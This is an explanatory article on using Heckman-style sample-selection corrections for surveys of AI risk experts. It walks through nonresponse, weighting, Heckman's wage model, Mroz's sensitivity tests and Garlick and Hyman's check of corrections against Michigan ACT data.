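# Heckman-style correction for sample selection in surveys of AI risk experts

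## What is missing when experts select themselves

In surveys of AI risk experts, researchers ask people who know the technology how likely it is to lead to disaster, usually human extinction or something about as bad. Such surveys date back to at least 1973, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

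Survey figures like these describe the people who answered, who may differ from the people a reader has in mind. People choose to work on AI risk, often because they already think the risk is high, and then choose whether to answer a survey. Statisticians use "selection" to mean any process that makes the people in the data differ systematically from the people one wants to know about.

The Heckman correction is one attempt to correct for selection. The economist James Heckman devised it in the 1970s for wage data, which have the same problem. A researcher may want to know what all married women could earn, but only women with jobs have a wage to report. The method uses an outcome equation for the wage, or here the risk estimate, and a selection equation for who appears in the data. The analyst uses the selection equation to compute an extra term, the inverse Mills ratio, and adds it to the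 outcome equation to account for selection. How well this can work for AI risk surveys depends on which experts are missing and why.

### Where people drop out

A survey can lose people at four points, the earliest being their choice of career. *AI Risk Surveys*, a list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that also polls AI researchers, includes a survey of "people working on long-term AI risk". Someone who read the arguments about AI risk as a student, found them weak and became a database engineer may know them nearly as well as the respondents do, but would not have been invited.

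A sampling frame is the list of people from which a surveyor draws invitees. Müller and Bostrom used four in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (machines with broad, human-like ability), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked everyone to suppose that machines could one day do most human jobs, and to give the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean answers were 18%, 24%, 6% and 8%, respectively. The lists don't account for all of that spread, since 65% of the people on the general intelligence list replied and only 10% of the Greek association did. The groups were also small, with 26 replies from the Greek members and 29 from the most cited authors. A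 frame can also include people who don't belong. AI Impacts reports that one survey of AI experts invited Zach Stein-Perlman, who was not an AI expert.

Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person never answers, and it is usually the largest loss that can be counted. AI Impacts sends its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to authors from six leading publication venues. According to the survey's *FAQ*, about 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. The organisers described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that opinions about risk would have less influence on who replied.

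The last kind of missing data is item nonresponse, where a respondent skips a particular question. In the same survey, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the most skipped one, which asked when machines could take over the job of AI researcher. These gaps are small compared with the 85% of people who never took part.

The same formula gives the error from any of these losses. Let p be the share of the target population (the group whose average one wants) that answers, A the average of their answers, and B the average that everyone else would have given. The true average is pA + (1 − p)B, so the survey's figure is too high by (1 − p)(A − B). If one person in ten answers, the error is nine-tenths of the gap between A and B. If A and B are equal, there is no error, however few people reply. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove that the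 survey is wrong, and calculating the error requires B, which nobody has observed.

### Why an answer is missing

The reason for the nonresponse determines what one can infer about B. Statisticians classify these reasons using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin, whose 1976 paper has the first definition of "missing at random", according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013).

Answers that are missing by chance only shrink the sample. For example, AI Impacts fits in more questions by showing most of them to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, so the people who saw a question differ only by chance from those who didn't.

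Other experts are missing at random given observed traits. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of authors from two large 2018 machine learning conferences, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of output and citations) than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia. If academic and company researchers disagree about risk, but respondents and nonrespondents within each group think alike, the analyst can correct the average by giving each company researcher slightly more weight. The technical literature calls this simply "missing at random", although the randomness holds only among people with the same recorded traits.

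Nonresponse is hard to correct when it depends on the answer the expert would have given. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, was a keynote speaker at one of the conferences that Müller and Bostrom polled. He refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. His opinion kept him out of the sample, and giving more weight to the senior philosophers who did reply would not recover it, because they did not feel as he did.

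The problem can arise without open refusals like this. Suppose people who read about AI risk in their spare time are both more worried and more willing to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI. If nobody has recorded what they read, the effect on the average is the same.

Müller and Bostrom tested whether sceptics were staying away from their survey. They picked 28 nonrespondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and they expected human-level machines no later than their groups' averages suggested. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about sceptics, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The comparison also concerned when such machines would arrive, not how dangerous they would be. The people most like Dreyfus would presumably be among the 25 who did not reply.

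Other surveyors compare the traits of respondents and nonrespondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 399 nonrespondents with its 406 respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. It concluded that those traits could not be causing a large bias, but it could not rule out bias from things it had not measured. No comparison of traits can rule that out. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's condition as the weakest simple one under which an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data, but the condition cannot be tested without the missing answers.

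### Whose average

Even a perfect correction has to aim at somebody's average, and "what unselected experts think" is ambiguous.

The average expert opinion could mean the average among everyone invited to the survey. In that case, the surveyor knows who did not reply, can look up their employers and citation counts, and could in principle find the true average by persuading them all to respond. The correction needed is for nonresponse.

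The average expert opinion could also mean the average across a wider profession, such as everyone who does AI research or engineering. The analyst must then also correct for the sampling frame, which requires knowing something about people who were never on it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found no ready list of AI researchers, so they collected 165,226 names from papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint server and wrote to 99,516 of them. Engineers who publish nothing had no chance of being invited. Weighting alone can't correct for this because there are no respondents from that group to weight up, so the analyst has to assume that unpublished engineers resemble some of the published authors.

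A third reading is the average opinion that people outside the field would hold if they had been through the same training. This is the closest to what critics usually mean when they say that worried people become AI safety researchers. Even a full survey response from every accountant would not reveal this average, because an accountant who has never studied the subject has not yet formed a trained estimate. Heckman's wage problem is similar, because a woman without a job has no wage, only a wage she would get if she worked. The correction must account for entry into the field and separate what people believed before they entered from what the work taught them.

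In *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected to an unqualified survey result on AI risk by comparing it to the philosophy of religion. Most specialists in that field are theists, but it would be wrong to quote them as evidence that most philosophers are. The comparison is a good argument against confusing specialists with the whole profession, but it leaves open whether the specialists are right. Theists may be drawn to the subject, or studying the arguments may make people theists, and a count of specialists would be the same in either case.

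### Log-odds

Analysts often convert risk estimates to log-odds before analyzing them. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. An estimate of 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes about −2.9, 1% becomes about −4.6 and 0.1% becomes about −6.9.

Converting probabilities to log-odds spreads out the small numbers. Someone who says 1% thinks the danger is ten times greater than someone who says 0.1%, yet on the ordinary scale they are less than one percentage point apart. The conversion also removes the bounds at 0 and 100%. The classic Heckman model treats the unexplained part of the outcome as normally distributed, and a normal curve centered on 5% and wide enough to include people who say 60% would put many others below zero. With log-odds, any shift up or down still gives a valid probability.

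*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people who chose to attend an event at Harvard with AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023. The median probability given for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was about 50% among the audience and 5% among the researchers. That is a gap of 2.9 in log-odds, the same as the gap between 5% and about 0.3%. Self-selection probably accounts for part of it, but the wording, answer format and date also differed.

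Using log-odds creates two complications. The first is that averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. If three people say 0.1%, 5% and 50%, their mean probability is 18%, but their mean log-odds converts back to 3.6%. An analyst who compares a corrected figure of one kind with an uncorrected figure of the other will mistake a change of scale for an effect of selection. The second is that an answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the analyst has to decide how to handle it, and replacing it with 0.1% rather than 0.0001% can move the average a good deal. Coarse questionnaires make this worse. Müller and Bostrom took answers in steps of one percentage point, so a person who meant one in ten thousand had to enter 0% or 1%.

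### Why weighting is hard: Pew's experts

The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is weighting. If women are half of a population and 40% of the respondents, each woman's answer counts for 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and each man's for 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The calculation is simple, but the population share of 0.5 has to come from outside the survey.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed the public and AI experts in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) weighted the answers of 5,410 American adults to match government and other reference surveys on age, gender, education, race, party affiliation and other characteristics. Pew had no existing list of AI experts, so it built one from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Of the 8,377 possible experts on the list, 1,013 completed the questionnaire, a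 response rate of 12%. Pew left their answers unweighted because there is "no definitive source of population benchmarks" for AI experts, and cautioned that the results represent only the experts who responded.

The difference between the two surveys was that Pew knew the makeup of the adult population but not that of the expert population. The adult survey had the lower response rate, with a cumulative rate of 3%, counting everyone lost since the first recruitment letter, compared with 12% for the experts.

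The missing benchmark matters for gender because men and women answered differently. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and the overall figure was 56%. At those rates, the overall figure would be 60% if one expert in ten were a woman, and just under 50% if half were. Women made up 21% of the respondents, but Pew did not design the study to measure the make-up of the AI workforce and does not claim that this is the right share. The AI Impacts figure, about one woman in ten among the authors it surveys, would be the wrong benchmark because Pew deliberately added meetings on fairness, ethics and policy to the technical conferences.

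To correct a survey of opinions about risk, one would most like to weight by how worried people already were, but unlike gender, this is not recorded in any census. Pew's contact records provide little information about it either, because 6,850 of the people who did not complete the questionnaire never logged on and only 41 refused or broke off. Pew also rewrote its invitation after a poor start to give the topic more prominence, whereas AI Impacts kept its own invitation vague. A prominent topic may well bring in more replies but also attract people with strong opinions. Pew's margin of error of 3.1 percentage points covers only the chance variation of a random sample, not this kind of selection.

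In the same survey, 20% of the experts who responded thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within twenty years. If the 88% who did not respond would have said so half as often, the figure for the whole list would be about 11%. If they would have said so 1.5 times as often, it would be about 29%.

### Whether anyone has applied the correction

Searches of the web and preprint servers, repeated in October 2026, found many remarks about selection in AI risk surveys but no published Heckman correction of such a survey, though an unpublished attempt may exist. Most of the remarks say that worried people are overrepresented, but a participant in the forum discussion *existential risk from ai survey results* suggested that unusually optimistic people might be more likely to give public estimates. Hardly any of the remarks estimate the size of the bias. In a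 discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a defender of the survey complained that a critic had raised selection bias without quantifying it.

The closest thing to a correction comes from a survey on another subject. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written for the scientists' own papers. They invited 112,101 people and obtained usable ratings from 5,259. The researchers knew each invited person's field, yearly publications, yearly citations, years since first publication and previous use of AI. They used these traits to estimate each person's probability of responding, separately by field, and gave more weight to respondents whose estimated probability was low. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring about those five traits. But the method assumes, as the researchers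 state, that replying is unrelated to the rating among people with the same traits. Scientists who ignored the email because they dislike AI would break that assumption, and a Heckman correction is meant for such cases.

West, Little and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* that the Heckman model requires individual records for the people who were not selected. It also depends on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects who is in the data but has no direct effect on the outcome, and they note that the data cannot verify this. Surveyors could get these records for the people on an invitation list. For people who never entered the field, someone would have to decide who they are and find them. Economists studying married women's wages could get such records more easily, because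 household surveys record the age, schooling and children of women with and without jobs.

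## Married women's wages: how the correction works

Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977) used data from a household survey, the American National Longitudinal Survey of 1967. The sample was 1,735 white married women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 had worked for pay in 1966. For the other 923, Heckman had data on schooling, children and husbands' pay, but no wage.

Dropping those 923 women is harmless only if they would earn about the same as the 812 with jobs. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt this. Each woman has a reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she would take a job, and it depends on how much she values her time at home. She works if her best offer exceeds it. Other things equal, women with low offers are less likely to work, so the recorded wages come disproportionately from women with high offers. Similarly, a high estimate of AI risk can draw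 someone into AI safety.

The economist Reuben Gronau analysed this bias in 1974, when researchers were using working women's wages to estimate what other women could earn. In the same year, Heckman published a model that jointly estimated wages and the decision to work. He proposed a simpler method in 1976, and the standard reference for it is his 1979 *Econometrica* article, which grew out of the 1977 paper. Heckman remarked that economists had usually added a verbal warning about selection but left their estimates uncorrected.

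### Two equations

The outcome equation describes the wage that each woman would get if she worked:

y = xβ + u

Here y is the logarithm of her hourly wage, x is the set of recorded traits that affect her pay, such as schooling, and β is the effect of each. The set x also includes a constant, whose coefficient is the intercept. Everything else that affects her pay, such as talent or luck, is in u, which averages zero across all women.

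The selection equation describes her inclination to work:

s = zγ + v

She has a job if s is above zero. The analyst observes whether she works but not s itself. The traits in z include those in x and at least one excluded variable, which affects whether she works but has no direct effect on her pay. The term v represents the unrecorded causes of working. Since s has no natural unit, the analyst sets the standard deviation of v to 1. The standard deviation of u is σ, and rho (ρ) is the correlation between u and v.

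If ρ is zero, the unrecorded causes of working have nothing to do with pay, and an analyst who drops the women without jobs loses only precision. If ρ is positive, women whose records make them unlikely to work, but who work anyway, also tend to earn more than would be predicted from their records. The reservation wage gives a reason to expect this, because a good offer raises both pay and the inclination to work. But Heckman warned in a footnote that the women with jobs need not be the more productive ones. If an extra dollar of unrecorded earning power comes, on average, with more than an extra dollar on the reservation wage, ρ is negative and the working women's average wage is too low.

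### Where the inverse Mills ratio comes from

The correction depends on the average of u among women with jobs. Across all women, u averages zero, but a woman with traits z works only if v is greater than −zγ, so the average among women with jobs can differ from zero.

Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. In that case u splits into two parts:

u = ρσv + e

where e averages zero and is independent of v. The fact that a woman works is informative about v but not about e, so the average of u among working women is ρσ times the average of v among them.

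To find the average of v, let φ be the standard normal density (the height of the bell curve) and Φ the cumulative probability (the area to the left of a point). A share Φ(zγ) of the women with traits z have jobs. The average of v over this group is the integral of tφ(t) from −zγ upwards, divided by Φ(zγ). The slope of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the integral comes to φ(zγ), and the average is

λ = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

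This is the inverse Mills ratio. The mean log wage of working women with traits x and z is therefore

xβ + ρσλ

The ratio λ depends only on the share of similar women who work. It is 0.03 when 99% of them work, 0.35 at 80%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. The product ρσλ equals (1 − p)(A − B), the general formula for the error in a selected average. Using ρσλ removes the unknown B from the formula because the normal curve is used to infer it.

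A regression on working women alone omits λ, which belongs in the equation. Heckman saw that the problem of missing wages was therefore also one of a missing explanatory variable, which economists already knew how to handle. He used Gronau's case as an example. Small children make a woman less likely to work and so raise λ. If the regression omits λ, children can appear to affect wages even if they don't. Heckman read such a pattern as possible evidence of selection, but it would also appear if children did affect their mothers' pay.

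### Estimating the model

In the first of the method's two steps, the analyst estimates γ with a probit, using data on all the women, with and without jobs. A probit is a regression that here models the probability of working as Φ(zγ). In Heckman's probit, each child under six lowered the index zγ by about 0.5. If a woman would otherwise have had a 50% chance of working, one small child reduced it to 31%. The analyst then uses the estimated index to calculate λ for each woman.

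The analyst then regresses the working women's log wages on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, so testing whether it is zero tests for selection. Unless ρσ is zero, ordinary standard errors are wrong, because λ is itself an estimate and the spread of the women's wages varies with λ. Heckman derived the correct formula. He also noted that the procedure can imply a ρ outside the range −1 to 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

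The probit works only if the sample is what Heckman calls "censored", meaning the analyst can use it to estimate each person's chance of inclusion. Otherwise the sample is "truncated". An invitation list that still includes the nonrespondents is a censored sample, but a survey of AI safety specialists is truncated with respect to people who considered the field and chose another. Heckman pointed out that the distinction disappears if the analyst knows the chance of inclusion from another source.

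The alternative to the two steps is maximum likelihood, which estimates everything at once. Azzalini, Kim and Kim (2018), in *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables*, set out the formula. A woman without a job contributes the probability of not working, 1 − Φ(zγ). A woman with a job contributes the density of her wage multiplied by the probability that a woman with that wage and those traits works:

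(1/σ) φ(r) × Φ( (zγ + ρr) / √(1 − ρ²) ), where r = (y − xβ)/σ

A computer then searches for the values of β, γ, σ and ρ that maximize the product of all these contributions. According to Azzalini and colleagues, Heckman's 1976 paper already contained an expression leading to this formula, and he offered the two steps because computers were limited. The likelihood in Heckman's 1974 model could also have several peaks, so a search might stop at the wrong one. He recommended starting the search from the two-step estimates.

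Standard statistical packages now offer both the two-step method and maximum likelihood. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (Ding, 2014) describes the two-step method as less precise but more tolerant of departures from joint normality. This is because its second step uses only the average of u at each value of v, while maximum likelihood uses the whole shape of the wage distribution. If ρ isn't zero, selection makes a normal distribution lopsided, so maximum likelihood treats lopsided wages as evidence of selection. But wages may be lopsided for other reasons, as may experts' opinions about AI risk.

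### Free childcare: an example by hand

Suppose a town gives free childcare to half of its married women, chosen by lottery, and the two halves are otherwise alike. Free childcare affects who works but not the wage any woman could earn, so it is the excluded variable. The analyst observes the first two rows of this table and computes the third.

| | Free childcare | No free childcare |
|---|---|---|
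| Share who work | 80% | 50% |
| Mean log wage of those who work | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Inverse Mills ratio | 0.350 | 0.798 |

Each ratio is the standard normal density at a point divided by the share of the distribution below that point. At 0, the density is 0.399 and the share is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798. At 0.842, the density is 0.280 and the share is 0.8, so the ratio is 0.280/0.8 = 0.350.

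There are no other traits in this example, so xβ is just the population mean, μ. The formula for the mean among working women gives one equation for each group:

2.27 = μ + 0.350ρσ

2.36 = μ + 0.798ρσ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.09 = 0.448ρσ, so ρσ is 0.20. Then μ = 2.27 − 0.350 × 0.20 = 2.20. The plain average over all the working women is 2.30, so if the wages are in dollars an hour, the correction lowers the typical wage from about $10 to about $9.

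To separate ρ from σ, the analyst also needs the spread of wages. Suppose the log wages of the working women without free childcare have a standard deviation of 0.367. Selection narrows the spread, so the analyst has to correct for it. Under the normal model, the correction for this group adds (ρσλ)² to the variance, raising it from 0.135 to 0.16, so σ is 0.40 and ρ is 0.5. If a survey of experts has the same kind of selection, the replies will understate how much the whole profession disagrees.

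The estimate of 2.20 comes partly from the data and partly from the assumption of normality. Because the lottery made the two halves alike, the town's women can be divided into three groups. Half would work with or without free childcare, and their mean log wage is 2.36. Another 30% work only if childcare is free, and their mean must be (0.8 × 2.27 − 0.5 × 2.36)/0.3, or 2.12, to produce the 2.27 in the table. The last 20% work in neither case, so their wages are never observed, and their mean of 1.92 comes entirely from that assumption. If it were 1.70, the population mean would be 2.16, and if it were 2.12, the same as the second group's, the population mean would be 2.24.

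The uncertainty is fairly small because only a fifth of the women are in this position. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the unseen group would be about 85% of the people contacted, minus however many the excluded variable could lead to respond.

### What the correction changed in Heckman's data

In Heckman's model, wages depend on schooling and work experience. The decision to work also depends on young children, the husband's hourly wage and the family's assets, and he excluded these three variables from the wage equation.

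Married women's wages are the usual textbook example of the correction, but it hardly changed the other coefficients in Heckman's wage equation. He found some sign of selection, but the test result was marginal. He judged the uncorrected equation to be the best, though he saw little difference between it and the corrected one.

The correction mattered more when Heckman used it to study how many hours women worked. He found strong evidence of selection, and correcting for it increased the estimated effects. In his preferred version, a 1% rise in a woman's wage went with a 4.5% rise in her hours, which he thought "unduly large".

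Heckman's results also depended on how he treated work experience. Women who had worked a lot in the past were more likely to be working in 1966, partly because of the same unrecorded inclination that had led them to work before. He therefore also ran the model with predicted experience in place of actual experience. He computed the prediction from each woman's schooling, the number of her young children, the family's assets and her husband's age, schooling and pay. This roughly halved the coefficient on experience in the selection equation, from 0.098 to 0.046 per year.

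### Mroz's test of the assumptions

By the mid-1980s, economists' many published estimates of how married women's hours respond to pay varied widely. Mroz (1987), in *The Sensitivity of an Empirical Model of Married Women's Hours of Work*, reproduced most of that range from a single data set by changing the assumptions one at a time. He used 753 married white women from a 1976 household survey, 428 of whom had worked in 1975.

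The highest and lowest published estimates both came from Heckman's 1976 paper. One implied that an extra dollar of hourly pay would lead a woman to work 1,462 more hours a year, and the other that it would lead her to work 499 fewer. The working women in Mroz's sample averaged 1,303 hours a year, so neither estimate is believable. The negative one was only a starting value for a further calculation, and Mroz suspected that it was very imprecise.

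The next table gives his own estimates of how many more hours a year a woman would work for an extra dollar of hourly pay, at a wage of $4.50. In the right-hand column, he used the women's past work experience to predict their wages and, in the corrected versions, whether they worked.

| Method | Without past experience | With past experience |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 10 | 149 |
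| Two-step, normal | 14 | 27 |
| Two-step, lognormal | 24 | 36 |
| Two-step, logistic | 15 | 35 |
| Tobit | 58 | 910 |

The standard errors are about 50 hours in every row except the last, where they are about 80 and 240.

The Tobit model is stricter than Heckman's. It assumes that a single quantity determines both whether a woman works and how many hours she works, which amounts to fixing the correlation at 1. Mroz's tests rejected it. When he allowed past experience to affect hours directly, the Tobit figure of 910 fell to about 15. We would be making the same kind of assumption if we supposed that people work on AI safety if and only if their risk estimate exceeds some threshold.

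Mroz assumed a different distribution for the unrecorded causes of working in each of the three two-step rows, and the estimates agree closely. This is some reassurance about the normality assumption, though only for the effect of pay on hours.

Mroz could reject the hypothesis of no selection bias only when he used past experience to predict wages (right-hand column). Without experience (left-hand column), the corrected and uncorrected estimates are so close that he couldn't reject it. Women who have worked for many years tend to like working, and they work longer hours for reasons other than their pay, so using experience to predict wages inflated the uncorrected estimate. The correction removed most of that inflation.

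Mroz traced one of Heckman's large estimates to the selection equation. In work published in 1980, Heckman computed λ from a probit that treated past experience as unrelated to the unrecorded causes of working. He then tested that assumption jointly with the absence of selection bias, and the test rejected the two together. Mroz pointed out that, after such a rejection, the λ from that probit is wrong, and so are the estimates that use it. A survey analyst could make the same mistake by predicting replies from whether people had read about AI risk before, since past reading, like past work, may reflect the inclination the model is supposed to correct for.

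The correction also made the estimates less precise. Without it, Mroz estimated that each child under six was associated with 337 fewer hours of work a year, with a standard error of 131. With the normal two-step correction, and with past experience left out of the model, the estimate was 183 fewer hours, with a standard error of 408. Small children strongly affect whether women work, so the number of small children and λ contain much of the same information, and the sample of 428 women was too small to separate their effects.

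### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption is joint normality, which supplied the mean for the women who never work in the childcare example. The two-step method requires slightly less. It needs only v to be normal and the average of u to rise or fall in proportion to v. Azzalini and colleagues report that critics often fault the model for its sensitivity to normality. Ding reanalysed three real data sets and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The conclusion about whether selection was present also depended heavily on the distribution assumed. Mroz's closer agreement may be partly due to the high share of women in his sample who worked.

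The analyst must also have an excluded variable, which affects participation but has no effect of its own on the outcome. The first condition is easy to check in the probit, but the second is a matter of judgment. Suppose that free childcare raises wages by 5%, perhaps because mothers can accept better jobs with less convenient hours. Then 0.05 of the first group's 2.27 has nothing to do with selection. Solving the equations again gives a ρσ of 0.31 and a mean of 2.11 for women without free childcare, so ignoring the direct effect would make the estimate 0.09 too high.

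The error is larger if the excluded variable is weak. If free childcare raised the share of women working only from 50% to 55%, the two inverse Mills ratios would be 0.798 and 0.720, and the same neglected 5% would make the estimated mean log wage too high by about 0.51, or two-thirds in dollars. Sampling error grows in the same way. The analyst can also fit the model without an excluded variable, because λ is a curved function of the traits in z, but the correction then depends entirely on that curvature.

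Heckman's own exclusions are debatable. Children may affect a mother's pay directly, for instance if an employer passes her over for promotion, and a husband's wage may reflect the local labour market where his wife also looks for work.

Finally, the excluded variable must not push people in opposite directions. The selection equation gives each woman the same γ, so in the model free childcare can bring a woman into work or leave her decision unchanged, but it can't put her out of work. But some women in the town may earn their living by minding other people's children, and free public childcare could put them out of work. The 30-point difference in employment would then be the net result of some women entering work and others leaving it, and 2.12 would no longer be the average of any actual group. A survey reminder that persuades some people to respond and irritates others into refusing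 would cause the same problem.

### Slopes and averages

Most users of the correction want to estimate slopes, such as how much an extra year of schooling adds to wages or how hours respond to pay. A population average is harder to estimate. In an equation with no traits, y = μ + u, the average is the intercept μ. With traits in the equation, the average is the intercept plus each trait's coefficient times its population mean.

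Heckman showed that if everyone has the same chance of being in the data, λ is the same for everyone and the correction term is a constant. A regression that ignores selection will then estimate the slopes correctly, and only the intercept will be biased. Suppose that half of the women in the childcare example work, whatever their schooling. The regression would estimate the effect of schooling correctly but overestimate the average log wage by 0.16.

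Correcting for selection barely changed the wage coefficients in Heckman's data, and Mroz's preferred estimates of the response to pay were small with or without a correction. Both results concern slopes, but the average risk estimate among AI researchers depends on the intercept. They are therefore weak evidence about how much selection biases that average.

The intercept also depends more on normality. Without that assumption, the mean among working women is μ + g(p), where p is the chance of working and g is an unknown function. An excluded variable can show how g changes with p. In the childcare example, g is 0.09 lower when p is 80% than when it is 50%. But the data can't determine the level of g, because adding 0.1 to μ and subtracting 0.1 from g everywhere leaves every observed wage as likely as before.

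The level of g is known only at p = 1, where everyone works and there is no selection. An analyst who doesn't assume a distribution therefore needs people whose wages are almost certain to be observed. Econometricians call this identification at infinity, because Φ(zγ) approaches 1 only as zγ grows without limit. In 1990 Heckman proposed estimating the intercept from people whose index, zγ, exceeds a high threshold. In 1998 Donald Andrews and Marcia Schafgans replaced the sharp threshold with weights that rise gradually, and worked out how precise the estimate is in large samples.

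If a third group of women in the town received free childcare and a cash bonus for taking any job, and 99% of them worked, their mean log wage would be about 2.205. That would give the analyst the population mean to within about half a percent, without using the normal curve. This works only if the excluded variable is the reason nearly all of them work. Nearly all surgeons work too, but their average wage is not what other women would earn.

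This approach also uses very little of the data, because it estimates the intercept only from people with a high chance of being observed. Expert surveys may have no such people. Of the people on Müller and Bostrom's general intelligence list, 65% replied, and at that rate the inverse Mills ratio is still 0.57.

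## Michigan's compulsory entrance exam: corrections checked against full data

Heckman and Mroz could compare their estimates only with other estimates, because nobody knew what women without jobs would have earned. A change in Michigan's school policy made it possible to check corrections against actual exam scores. High school students there used to choose whether to take the ACT, a college entrance exam scored from 1 to 36, and those who did well at school were more likely to take it. In 2007 the state began to require it of everyone. Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, applied eight correction methods to the self-selected scores from before the change and compared the results with the nearly complete scores from after it.

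### Two cohorts

The earlier cohort had 97,108 students who were in 11th grade, the second-to-last year of high school, in 2004–05, and 64.1% of them took the ACT. The later cohort, from 2007–08, had 99,906 students, and 98.5% took it. Garlick and Hyman excluded the two years in between because some schools adopted the policy early and some districts late. They had state records of the sex, race, home address and other test results of students in both cohorts, whether or not they took the ACT, so they could estimate each student's chance of taking it.

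To estimate how the non-takers would have scored, they reweighted the later cohort to resemble the earlier one in traits such as race and school location, then subtracted the number of earlier test-takers at each score. The remaining students represent the earlier non-takers. Their mean score was 17.65, compared with 20.85 for the takers, and this 3.2-point gap is the B of the error formula. Non-takers made up about 35% of students, so the earlier average was too high by 0.35 × 3.2, or 1.1 points (the article's main text gives 1.3). Under the normal model, an error of that size implies a ρσ of about 2 and a ρ of about 0.4.

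About 24% of the non-takers would have scored above the takers' median. Some researchers had dealt with missing scores by assuming that everyone who skipped the test would have fallen below some low score. That assumption would have been badly wrong in Michigan.

Garlick and Hyman used two excluded variables: the driving distance from a student's home to the nearest test centre, and the number of test dates with severe weather near that centre in the preceding 24 hours. Both could keep a student from taking the exam without affecting how well the student would do on it. Moving from the 1st to the 99th percentile of these obstacles lowered the chance of taking the exam by 10 to 13 percentage points. They checked for a direct effect on achievement using maths and English tests that students took in school regardless. After they controlled for other traits, the same move shifted those results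 by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

If the share of students taking the test rises from 58% to 70%, the inverse Mills ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and with a ρσ of 2 the takers' mean ACT score falls by about 0.35 points. The correction relies on this fall, but the check could miss a violation of the exclusion restriction that is most of its size. A direct effect of 0.05 standard deviations, for example, is worth about 0.25 points.

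### What the corrections recovered

Garlick and Hyman judged each method by the slopes it estimated, such as the score gap between richer and poorer students with otherwise similar records. They compared each slope from the earlier cohort with the same slope in the later cohort and averaged the squared differences.

The simplest method was an uncorrected ordinary regression on the test-takers. Tobit, which Mroz's tests had rejected for working hours, assumes that a threshold score determines who takes the exam. Heckman's normal model was fitted with and without the excluded variables. The other four methods don't assume a normal distribution. They estimate each student's chance of taking the exam either from a logit (a close relative of the probit) that includes squares and combinations of traits, or by matching the student to the 100 most similar students. Then they either add a polynomial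 in that chance to the score equation, in place of the inverse Mills ratio, or compare students whose chances are nearly equal, so that the selection term cancels out.

The table gives the average squared error of the slopes, so smaller is better. In columns further to the right, the analyst knows more about each student.

| Method | Demographics only | Plus school and district data | Plus other test scores |
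|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.380 | 0.336 | 0.099 |
| Tobit | 1.249 | 0.522 | 0.307 |
| Normal model, no excluded variable | 7.537 | 2.221 | 1.754 |
| Normal model, with excluded variables | 2.264 | 0.445 | 0.850 |
| Polynomial, logit | 1.962 | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| Polynomial, matching | 0.823 | 0.369 | 0.103 |
| Cancelling, logit | 0.317 | 0.519 | 0.380 |
| Cancelling, matching | 1.219 | 0.381 | 0.074 |

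No correction reliably beat the uncorrected regression. Two corrections did slightly better in one column each, by margins Garlick and Hyman considered negligible, but each did several times worse than the uncorrected regression in the column where the other did better. An analyst working in 2005, without the later scores, would have had no way to choose between them.

The normal model's errors were large enough to reverse a conclusion. American schools give free or cheaper lunches to children from poorer families, so researchers use these lunches as a sign of low income. In the later cohort, students who received them scored 2.87 points lower than other students of the same sex and race. The uncorrected regression on the earlier cohort put the gap at 1.84 points. Heckman's model put the poorer students 2.18 points ahead without an excluded variable, and only 0.12 points behind with the excluded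 variables.

The uncorrected figure is too small, as the theory predicts. Only 43% of the poorer students took the exam before 2007, compared with 69% of the others, so the poorer students in the data were a more select group. The uncorrected regression wasn't always the closest. With the fullest information, it put the gap between black and white students at 1.30 points when the actual gap was 0.70, and two of the flexible methods did very slightly better. Heckman's model with the excluded variables gave 2.49.

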